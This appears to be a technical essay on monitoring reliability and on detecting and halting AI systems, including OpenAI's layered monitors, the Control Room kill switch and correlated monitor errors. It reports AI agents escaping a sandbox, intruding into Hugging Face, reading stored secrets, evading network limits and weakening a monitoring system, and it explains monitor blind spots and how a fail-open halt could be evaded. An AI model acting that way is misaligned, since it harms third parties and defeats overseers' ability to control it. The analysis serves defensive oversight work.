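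The price is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 hosts each send a heartbeat every minute, and 1% of heartbeats get lost at random. If the receiver pages after three misses in a row, the expected number of false alarms is about:

1,000 hosts × 1,440 minutes × 0.01³ ≈ 1.4 a day

Waiting for five misses reduces this to one in 19 years and delays a real alert by two minutes. But losses are seldom independent. A brief network fault or a slow queue can delay every host's heartbeat at once and send 1,000 pages to one engineer. The receiver should combine them into a single alert that gives the number of silent hosts.

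The receiver can also fail, and the lack of alerts can then be mistaken for a sign that the monitored system is healthy. To catch this, two receivers at different companies can send each other heartbeats, or someone can stop the signal once a week and check that the page arrives.

### Buffering logs on the host

If the collector is down, an agent can keep its logs on the host's disk and send them later. The space it needs is the logging rate multiplied by the length of the outage. For a host that logs 2 MB per second and a collector that is down for six hours:

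2 MB per second × 21,600 seconds = 43,200 MB, or about 43 GB

Programs often log much more when things go wrong, because every failed request and retry produces an entry. If the incident triples the logging rate, the host needs about 130 GB of buffer space. A 43 GB buffer would fill in two hours.

Six hours may also be too short. In November 2023 a power failure at a data centre in Oregon disrupted Cloudflare's control plane and analytics for almost 41 hours. Buffering logs for that long at 2 MB per second would take about 290 GB, and more if the rate increased. Cloudflare (2023) had deliberately kept its logging system out of its most heavily protected group of servers because it expected logs to queue elsewhere in its network until the system returned. It had judged a delay in analytics acceptable, and most customers had no access to raw logs during the incident. Buffering preserves evidence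 for investigators, but it helps responders only if they can read the buffer on the host itself.

The agent also has to catch up afterwards. If the host can send 5 MB per second and produces new logs at 2 MB per second, the backlog shrinks by 3 MB per second. Clearing 43 GB then takes four hours, and clearing 130 GB takes twelve. If the host keeps logging at 6 MB per second, it never catches up. The agent should send live entries first, as in Datadog's redesign, and the collector should limit how fast all the hosts send their backlogs, or the surge may bring it down again.

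A large buffer can fill the host's disk and crash the programs that the logs describe. Giving the buffer its own partition with a fixed limit prevents this. When the buffer reaches that limit, it is better for the agent to discard routine entries first and keep errors, because discarding the oldest entries loses the start of the incident, which investigators usually want most. If the host is lost, the buffer is lost with it, as happened to some of Datadog's data, so the few records that must survive need an immediate second copy on another machine.

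### Releasing monitoring software in stages

Because a monitoring agent runs on every host, a bad version is a common cause of failure that can reach all of them within minutes. OpenAI's rollout took 29 minutes from first cluster to last. One recommendation, from ahmet.im, is to roll out one region at a time and wait 30 to 60 minutes after each batch. The wait should be longer than the longest cache lifetime (more than 20 minutes in OpenAI's case), or the damage may still be invisible when the next batch starts.

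Engineers usually roll out changes in batches from small clusters to large ones, which is the wrong order for catching a fault that grows with cluster size. They should change one large cluster early, at a time when they can tolerate losing it. They also have to measure the load on shared services, as OpenAI now plans to do.

Staging slows every change. Rolling out a change in eight batches, with an hour's wait for each, takes a full working day, and people are most tempted to skip the wait when fixing a security hole. Datadog's outage began with a mechanism for installing urgent security updates everywhere. One of Cloudflare's two large outages in late 2025 followed an instant worldwide change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw. In response, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* announced that configuration changes would go through the same controlled rollout as new software.

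Staging can also create false confidence. The change that brought down Rogers's network was the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the project high-risk at the start, but its scoring method lowered the rating after each successful phase. By the sixth phase the rating was "low", so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory. The earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was little evidence that this one was safe.

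### Emergency credentials

The last remedy is a way to log in when the login service is down. Engineers call this "break-glass" access, after the boxes that hold fire-alarm switches. It might use a key, kept in a safe, that a server can check without contacting any other system.

A more powerful account is not enough if signing in to it depends on the system that failed. During the AWS outage, some customers, including those using the root credential, an account's most powerful, could not sign in to the management console even in unaffected regions. Their requests went through a sign-in system that depended on the failed database. After its own outage, Datadog looked for circular dependencies in its recovery tools and added a manual override for each one it found. It also replaced a single site-wide service for issuing certificates with one in each cluster.

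A key that bypasses normal checks is valuable to a thief, and it may be out of date when somebody needs it. The owner should split it between two people, raise an alert whenever anyone uses it, and replace it after each use. That alert must not depend on the login service either. Responders who have to halt an AI system need the same kind of access, as the next section explains.

### Drills that remove one dependency at a time

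Facebook regularly ran "storm" drills, in which it took a whole data centre or region offline, and it credits them with a smooth restart in 2021, but it had never simulated losing the backbone. Rogers also ran drills, but they had not revealed that the operations centre lacked a backup connection or that staff would lose their phones. A tabletop discussion can cover only the dependencies that people know about, so a drill has to disconnect something to find the others. Datadog's responders, for example, did not know that any mechanism could update all their regions at once.

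Before starting, the team writes down what should happen, as Datadog does for its failure tests. It also checks that it can end the drill without relying on whatever the drill removes. The control-plane test should run in a copy of the system large enough to behave like the real one, and the other tests can start with one site or a few hosts. The time limits below are examples, and real limits should be based on the decisions people must make during an incident.

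| Remove | How | Evidence of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Block the DNS servers and clear every cache | A planted fault pages the engineer on duty within 5 minutes |
| Login | Turn off the login service for the response team | An engineer opens a live log with the emergency key, and a second person gets an alert about its use |
| Network | Cut a site's main connection and ban the company's own phones | Someone elsewhere restarts a machine at the site by the backup route |
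| Cloud region | Block all traffic to the region that holds the log store | The outside receiver sends a page, and responders read the last hour's logs from another copy |
| Control plane | Flood the API servers until ordinary commands fail | An engineer removes a test agent within 15 minutes |
| Collector | Stop it for six hours while a host writes one numbered entry per second at three times the usual log volume | All 21,600 numbers are in the store afterwards, and live entries arrived on time during the catch-up |

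An observer who is not taking part in the test should record the times with a clock and notebook that don't depend on the system. A green dashboard is not evidence that the monitoring works, because a frozen dashboard stays green too. The observer needs to see the planted fault arrive or the test agent disappear.

Each test should run long enough for caches to expire and small batteries to drain, and at least one should start at night without warning the person on duty. Once the tests that remove one system at a time pass, the team can remove the network, name lookup and login together, since Facebook lost much of its access at once. If an engineer gets through by improvising, the drill still counts as a failure, and the team should turn the improvised fix into a tool or a written step before repeating the drill.

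## Getting from an AI alert to a halt

An emergency key is useful only once somebody knows there is something to stop. To detect this, companies that train large AI models rely partly on AI monitors, which are classifiers or models that examine another model's activity and raise alerts. But an alert doesn't stop the model by itself. OpenAI's incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026 show how much can go wrong between a model's first unauthorised action and the point when it can no longer act.

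### Five links in series

Five things have to happen in order:

1. Coverage: a monitor examines the activity. (The word also means the share of all activity that the monitors examine.)
2. Detection: the monitor recognises the activity as serious.
3. Delivery: the alert reaches somebody who can act on it.
4. Decision: that person decides to stop the activity.
5. Halt: the activity actually stops.

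If any one link fails, the activity continues. Suppose each link works nine times in ten when the earlier ones have worked. The chance that the whole chain works is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

A perfect detector would raise that only to 0.66. The delays also add up, so even if every step works, the halt can come after the damage is done.

### OpenAI's staged monitors

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes monitors that work in stages. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning, its tool use and the sequence of events. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to produce output,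 though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

OpenAI published a fuller description on October 29. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* lists four layers:

| Layer | What does the examining | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
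| 2 | Investigating agents, one for security and one for alignment | The agent's history, with the option of running code in isolation |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive workloads | Network logs, system measurements and earlier incidents |

The layers save money because the expensive ones process only what the cheap ones pass on. But they run in series, so any layer can dismiss a real case, and they don't provide redundancy for detection. If each of three layers passes on 95% of the real cases it receives, about 86% reach people. Two kinds of activity skip layer 0 and go straight to the reviewing model: reinforcement learning on the most advanced models, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

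OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that layer 0 did not flag. If layer 0 cannot recognise some kind of misbehaviour, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the *n* separate actions in an incident is 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is 5% for a single action, 51% for 14 and 90% for 45. The sample is therefore unlikely to catch one quick, harmful act but fairly likely to catch behaviour that goes on for hours. It also lets OpenAI estimate how much layer 0 misses, because each case in the sample represents about 20 in the unflagged activity.

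When the August system identified a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it paged the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is a good rule because it requires the teams to justify continuing. Without it, an engineer who is unsure about an alert is likely to let an expensive training run continue, because stopping it needs a strong reason.

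OpenAI's various targets give a rough upper limit for the whole chain:

| Step | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| The activity waits for the next check | 30 minutes |
| The monitor raises an alert | 30 minutes |
| People try to clear the alert | 30 minutes |
| The halting system cuts off the model | 35 seconds |

That comes to about an hour and a half, though in October OpenAI was still moving towards the 30-minute limit in the first row. Alerts usually arrive within about 15 minutes when paging is on, which shortens the total to about 75 minutes, but an agent can still do a lot in that time.

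The monitors examine the model's actions without delaying them. NDTV Profit reports that when a training sample triggers an alert, OpenAI also keeps the sample and its reward unchanged. The company had found that a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its reasoning may learn to hide it. That is a sensible reason to keep alerts out of the rewards, but it doesn't rule out checking some actions before they run. It would be safer to make the agent wait for a check before the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a store of records.

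### July: an evaluation without monitors

In July 2026, during internal tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on these tests. The quality of those monitors therefore made no difference.

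OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists what its staff and ordinary security tools detected beforehand. In late May, an internal team saw that agents had internet access they should not have had. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about network activity in the research environment. Responders traced the alert to one of the cyberattack evaluations, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

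Heavy use by agents took down an internal service, and on July 5 responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the service and fixed the weakness they had found. But the incident response leaders did not know how significant the agents' behaviour was, and the cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13.

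So the June alert worked up to the point of decision, but the decision was wrong. It probably looked reasonable at the time. The run was meant to involve hacking, so a responder who found hacking had a ready explanation, as the Three Mile Island crew did for the hot drain pipe. Tracing an alert to a known test shows where the activity came from, but before clearing the alert, a responder also needs evidence that the activity stayed within the test.

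The halt was also slow. A security tool flagged unusual requests at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards, the pause would have come at about 12:33.

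OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it wanted to stop. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had shut down, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29 it shut down one more low-traffic version from the same family. To halt a model completely, an organisation needs an accurate list of where every copy is running.

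### What the replay tested

OpenAI later ran its improved monitors on the recorded activity from July. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the isolated environment. That was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems, so responders would have had plenty of time to act.

This retrospective test is easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI built the expanded system after studying what had happened. Diario TI also reports that OpenAI uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors. The test covers only one incident, and a monitor that caught one such incident in 20 would have a 5% chance of passing.

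The replay also tested only the alert. It showed that the monitors would have raised one if they had covered that evaluation, but not how the people on duty would have responded. Two weeks before the real breach began, people on duty had let a related run continue. A better test would put a harmless imitation of the July activity into a live job and time every step up to a confirmed stop.

### Measuring coverage

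After July, OpenAI extended its monitors to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. According to the October account, the monitors by then covered all such work for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, most of the work done with somewhat weaker models, and all internal Codex traffic.

A list like this describes what the monitors are supposed to examine. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring as it was before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has fixed most of the weaknesses they reported and is still working on one.

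A monitor that misses 10% of traffic misses 10% of incidents only if the incidents are spread evenly over the traffic. Suppose a system runs 900 short sessions and 100 long ones, and an incident is nine times as likely in a long session. If the monitor misses all the long sessions, it misses 10% of the sessions but half of the incidents. The best way to find such gaps is to have the system that runs the agents number each piece of activity, have the monitor return the numbers it has examined, and have a separate program report what is missing and which kinds of work it came from.

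Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has disclosed similar problems. It found that its evaluations had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and its risk report describes a gap in classifier coverage of contractor chats. A single layer is a minimal cut set with one member, however strong the layer is. A list of users might have caught the contractor gap, which is easy to miss because people planning coverage tend to think of customers and employees. OpenAI drew much the same lesson about layers from what happened in July. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain very capable models, and reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

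### September: the run that did not stop

On September 20, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI's monitors covered the training run, and they quickly detected the access and delivered an alert. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that detection took about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

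Then the automatic stop failed, and staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If people know that a system stops dangerous runs automatically, a run that is still going looks as if it has passed the system's safety checks.

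Operators can avoid mistaking a stop order for an actual stop by displaying the order and the result separately, unlike the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed only the order. One indicator would show that a stop has been ordered. Another would use data from the machines running the model to show when it last produced output. If output is still appearing a minute after the order, a separate alert should go to a named person, who would stop the run by hand.

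During the investigation, OpenAI also found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitors had underrated the severity of some of them. Some assessments had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had not contacted outside systems, when it had. A monitor for a security boundary has to record whether the agent crossed it, regardless of whether the agent gained anything by crossing.

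OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after this incident and resumed on October 1 without internet access.

### Control Room

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for halting research jobs. As Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes it, the process works like this:

1. A researcher starts a job, and its code gets a unique ID from Control Room. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough.
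2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room the ID. The engines then refuse all further requests from that job.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research code is scattered among many teams and changes constantly, whereas the engines have a few uniform paths that every request must take. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that this code may keep running after the stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. A program that the model has already started may keep running too, so responders also need a way to freeze the job's machines and cut their network connections.

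The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because each engine caches Control Room's recent answers. Some invented numbers show why OpenAI would accept this. Suppose 2,000 jobs send 50,000 requests a second between them. If the engines asked about each request, Control Room would have to answer 50,000 questions a second. If each job uses 20 engines and each engine remembers an answer for 30 seconds, the load falls to:

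2,000 × 20 / 30 ≈ 1,300 questions a second

The drawback is that an engine that got a "yes" just before the stop order keeps working until that answer expires. A job that uses many engines will usually have at least one with a recent answer, so the typical delay before the whole job stops is probably close to the maximum.

OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. This does not seem very urgent, because 35 seconds is under 1% of the hour and a half that the other steps may take. Removing the cache could also do some harm, because cached answers may keep jobs running during a brief fault in Control Room that would otherwise stop them all. One compromise is to also send each stop order directly to the engines and keep the expiring cached answers as a fallback. Most stops would then take effect almost immediately, and a lost message would delay a stop by no more than 35 seconds.

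### Why it fails towards stopping

Every research job now depends on one service, Control Room, and an analyst would normally try to remove such a shared dependency. In OpenAI's 2024 outage, for example, an overloaded control plane took ChatGPT down. But here, how the system fails matters more than the number of dependencies. If Control Room is unavailable, the engines deny all requests until it returns. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models in November, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

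Control Room is therefore a single point of failure for research, but its loss does not let a dangerous job continue. Because it fails closed, an agent that crashes it also cuts itself off. With a fail-open design, research could continue during an outage, but any fault that took down the service would remove the ability to halt anything, perhaps during an incident that called for a halt. An agent or intruder could also escape control by crashing it.

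Failing closed suits research because a model that produces no output is usually harmless. Stopping a reactor's cooling pump is dangerous, and stopping an AI system can be too. If a hospital or a power company depended on a model for urgent decisions, suddenly denying every request could hurt people, so the designers would have to provide a safe way to carry on without the model.

The drawback is that if Control Room is available 99.9% of the time, all the research that depends on it stops for almost nine hours a year. At 99.99% availability, it stops for 53 minutes. Thousands of jobs returning at once may also bring the service down again.

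Running several copies of Control Room can keep research going when one fails, but it can also weaken the halt. If an engine accepts approval from whichever copy answers first, a copy that missed a stop order may keep approving the job. If every copy must approve, a stop order needs to reach only one of them, but the failure of any copy stops all research. A reasonable compromise is to run three copies, require two approvals, and count a stop as complete only when at least two copies have recorded it. After that, any two copies include at least one that has recorded the stop, so the job can't get the two approvals it needs to continue. Research can still continue if one copy fails.

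Repeated needless stops would also tempt people to bypass the service. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room, which is probably as important as the permission check. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how much disruption needless stops cause.

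### A monitor that detects nothing

Control Room checks whether a job has permission, but not whether anything is monitoring it. Permission lasts until somebody withdraws it, and the 35 seconds start only when the stop order arrives. If a monitor crashes, loses its input or stops detecting misbehaviour, no stop order arrives. Control Room then keeps approving every request, so the chain as a whole fails open even though the halting service fails closed.

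OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that measurements from training and internal use depend on what the monitors can detect. A drop in alerts is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved unless somebody has tested the monitor over the same period.

One remedy is for Control Room to approve a job for, say, 10 minutes at a time instead of until further notice. It could renew the approval only after the monitor has returned the numbers of the latest activity it examined. If the monitor died, the approval would expire and the job would stop. This works like a heartbeat from the far end of a logging system, except that a missed heartbeat halts the job instead of paging someone. Research would then depend on the monitors as well as on Control Room, so this remedy is best kept for the most dangerous work until the monitors have proved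 reliable.

A monitor can send these receipts and still detect nothing, perhaps because an update has left it unable to interpret the model's internal activity. Two further checks help with this.

A drop in false alarms can reveal that a classifier has failed. Suppose a classifier normally passes 40 cases an hour to the next layer, nearly all of them harmless, and they arrive at random. The chance of seeing none in 15 minutes is e<sup>−10</sup>, or about one in 22,000, so 15 minutes of silence almost certainly means a fault. If the classifier normally passes on only two cases a day, 15 minutes of silence is expected and doesn't indicate a fault.

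Staff can also plant known examples of misbehaviour to test the monitors. If a working monitor catches 90% of them, it will miss three in a row only one time in 1,000. The examples should vary, because a monitor may detect only those used in earlier tests. When the service restarts after an outage, the monitors should be running and pass this test before the jobs they cover resume. If the monitors run on the same inference engines as the jobs, an outage of Control Room may have stopped them too.

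### Too many alerts for the same few people

False alarms limit how much OpenAI can use its monitors. In August, OpenAI wrote that its most severe alerts paged someone at any hour. But Diario TI, drawing on the October account, reports that only alerts from training the most advanced models could wake a responder at night, that other alerts went out in working hours, and that paging was off for internal Codex traffic. Under those rules, an alert raised at 5 p.m. on a Friday might wait 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is more than twice the 30-hour warning in the replay.

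Suppose monitors examine a million sessions a day, one of which contains a serious violation, and raise a false alarm on one harmless session in 10,000. Reviewers then get about 100 false alerts for each real one. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, finding the one violation takes about 34 hours of work a day, or more than four people on full shifts. The reviewers will also learn from experience that alerts are nearly always false.

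An incident makes this worse because it raises many alerts at once. Even if every monitor works and every alert arrives, the same few people must handle them all, so overload is a common cause of failure in the decision link. Suppose two responders are on duty and ten alerts arrive together. If each alert takes one responder 20 minutes, the pair can clear two within the 30-minute limit. The other eight jobs should then pause, including some harmless ones, but if the same two people have to order each pause, the pauses wait in the queue too. Adding another monitor that pages the same pair makes the queue longer.

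Automatic pausing can stop a job without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI's system can already pause a job in response to some critical alerts, and in October the company was working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. If the decision link failed, the activity would then stop, as it does when the halt link fails. Responders would still face a backlog, but paused jobs are much less dangerous than running ones.

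The researchers whose work has stopped bear the burden of a halt, and they will press for quick reviews. A responder with eight angry colleagues may start clearing alerts without reading them, which appears to follow the rule but defeats its purpose. It helps to group alerts from the same job, require a written reason for each dismissal, and have a second team on call for surges. Someone should also check a sample of dismissed alerts each week and plant a few violations among the live alerts to see whether tired responders still catch them.

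### Keeping the monitor out of the model's reach

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A monitored system should therefore not be able to change its monitor. This is hard to arrange because a coding agent often works with the permissions of the engineer who started it, and some engineers maintain the monitors. The agent needs its own, narrower permissions, which exclude the monitor's code, alert rules and paging settings even if the engineer has access to them.

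When an agent does have to help write monitoring code, a person on another team should approve the change before it takes effect. A program that the agent can't reach should also compare the live settings with the last approved copy and raise an alert if they differ. Credentials need the same care, because after agents read those for the security tool's sensors in July, OpenAI could no longer assume that only its own staff held them.

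The connections that carry monitoring data can be a weakness too. After July, OpenAI cut most of the links between its research environment and the internet but kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. Its own models then searched for weaknesses and found them in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Monitoring needs a path out of the system it covers, but logs can be sent one way, through a data diode to a store with no internet connection. Authentication needs a reply, so the service that checks logins would have to sit inside the isolated area.

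## Measuring whether AI monitors miss the same things

Keeping a monitor out of a model's reach does not help if the monitor fails to recognise misbehaviour. A second AI monitor can catch what the first misses, but two monitors that make the same mistakes are poor backups for each other, even if they run in different data centres on separate power and networks.

### Loss of service and shared blind spots

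Two monitors can share more than hardware. If both use the same base model, they start with the same gaps in knowledge. If their developers trained them on the same examples, a kind of misbehaviour missing from those examples is new to both. A gap in a shared prompt affects both. If both read the same log and it omits network connections, neither can detect a forbidden connection, however different the models are. If one company develops both, the same few people have probably decided what counts as serious.

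A monitor can also resemble the model it examines, and if it reasons much like that model, it may well accept the same bad arguments. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI was using its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review its internal coding agents in March 2026.

If one monitor crashes, its heartbeat stops and somebody can restart it. But two monitors that share a blind spot both keep running, return receipts for everything they examined and raise no alert, so their agreement looks like extra evidence that all is well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of models that unanimously gave the wrong answer to 4 of 198 science questions. On one chemistry question, all the models followed the convention of reporting enthalpy per mole, which was wrong in that case, so comparing their answers could not have revealed the error.

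### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

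Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with nothing obvious in common. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, compared with about 2 points for sharing a company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy in a different way. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond that:

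(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models are actually right or wrong together on 91% of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models behave as if they were independent, and 1 means they always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

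"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The paper also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

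Part of the correlation may come from errors in the answer keys. If 4% of a test's official answers are wrong, two perfect models will both appear to fail on exactly those questions. This matters most for accurate models, since they make few real mistakes.

### Calculating joint misses

Kim and colleagues' measure does not give the number that the owner of two monitors needs. A monitor that either raises an alert or doesn't can miss a bad event in only one way, so what matters is how often both monitors miss the same event. Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact formula for two safeguards that examine the same inputs. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of bad events, and the correlation between their misses is ρ:

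both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

When both miss the same share p, this simplifies to p² + ρp(1 − p). Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad events. If they are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss:

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%

| Correlation between misses | Bad events that both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
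|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor misses 55% of what the first one misses. The comparable beta factors for nuclear hardware are usually a few per cent.

An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT, Claude and Grok models to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Judging responses is different from spotting misbehaviour, so this figure is a starting guess until somebody tests the monitors themselves.

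Better monitors can be worth using even if their mistakes are more similar. Suppose two monitors improve until each misses only 2% of bad events, while the correlation between their misses rises to 0.8. They both miss the same 0.02² + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 1.6% of bad events, far less than the 5.5% before they improved. But adding the second monitor reduces misses only from 2% to 1.6%, so most of the protection comes from having one good monitor.

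With three monitors, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all three miss the same event. If each monitor misses 10% of events and any two both miss 5.5%, all three could miss anything from 1% to 5.5%. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The owner of three monitors should therefore count the events that all three miss instead of calculating the number from pairs.

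### Measuring joint misses on a test set

To measure joint misses, the owner needs a set of events that people already know are bad. Both monitors must examine the same events, with the alert thresholds they use in normal service. Testing each monitor on its own set shows how good each one is but not whether they fail together. For 200 bad events, the results might be:

| | B catches it | B misses it |
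|---|---|---|
| **A catches it** | 171 | 9 |
| **A misses it** | 9 | 11 |

Each monitor misses 20 of the 200 events (10%), and both miss the same 11 (5.5%). If their misses were independent, we would expect only two joint misses. The correlation between their misses is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5.

The uncertainty depends on the number of bad events in the test. Adding thousands of harmless ones helps to measure false alarms but gives no further information about misses. These are exact binomial intervals:

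| Bad events | Missed by both | 95% interval for the joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 | 2.8% to 9.6% |
| 400 | 22 | 3.5% to 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 55 | 4.2% to 7.1% |

So 200 events are enough to rule out the 1% joint miss rate that independence would give, but not to measure the rate precisely. Estimating a rate *q* with a 95% interval of about ±*h* takes about 3.84 × *q*(1 − *q*)/*h*² events. At a rate of 5.5%, that is about 500 events for ±2 percentage points and 2,000 for ±1. If a test finds no joint misses, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of events, so a test of 100 events with no joint misses still allows a rate of about 3%.

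These calculations assume that the events are independent. If someone wrote ten scenarios and made 20 small variations of each, the test may contain little more information than ten events would.

Real examples are hard to collect in such numbers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in about 2% and severe misrepresentation of success in about another 2%. At that rate, finding 200 examples of one behaviour means checking about 10,000 sessions, so most owners will have to plant some of their bad events.

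Someone should read every joint miss by hand, because a harmless event that the test's makers mislabelled as bad will look like a shared blind spot when both monitors correctly don't flag it. With 11 joint misses, even two wrong labels would change the result noticeably.

An owner might hope to skip the test set and compare the monitors' alerts on live traffic. Suppose the same 200 events had happened in ordinary use. Each monitor would flag 180 of them, with 171 on both lists, so reviewers would know of 189. The standard way to estimate a total from two overlapping lists assumes that the lists are independent:

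180 × 180 / 171 ≈ 189.5

By this estimate, about 0.5 events escaped both monitors, but 11 actually did. The monitors overlap so much because the same events are easy for both to detect, and this overlap makes their coverage look nearly complete.

### What a second monitor costs in false alarms

If an alert from either monitor counts, the pair raises more false alarms than either would alone. Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless sessions. The pair then raises one on 1.99% of them if the monitors' false alarms are independent, and on 1.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Differences between monitors therefore reduce misses but tend to increase the reviewers' work.

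Requiring both monitors to agree cuts false alarms sharply but lets through every bad event that either one misses. In the example where both monitors miss the same 5.5% of bad events, this rule would let through 14.5%.

Tests of each monitor alone do not reliably predict how often the combined monitors will raise false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a stack of seven safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from measuring each safeguard separately.

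A fair test of a second monitor compares the pair with the first monitor alone at the same number of false alarms. If the pair raises 1.5 times as many false alarms as the first monitor alone, the owner should lower the first monitor's threshold until it raises that many by itself, then measure how much it catches. The second monitor is worth having only if the pair catches more.

### A different model family

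The cheapest change is to rewrite the prompt, but this does little to make monitors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

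Rewording the prompt or changing the order of the possible answers left this number almost unchanged.

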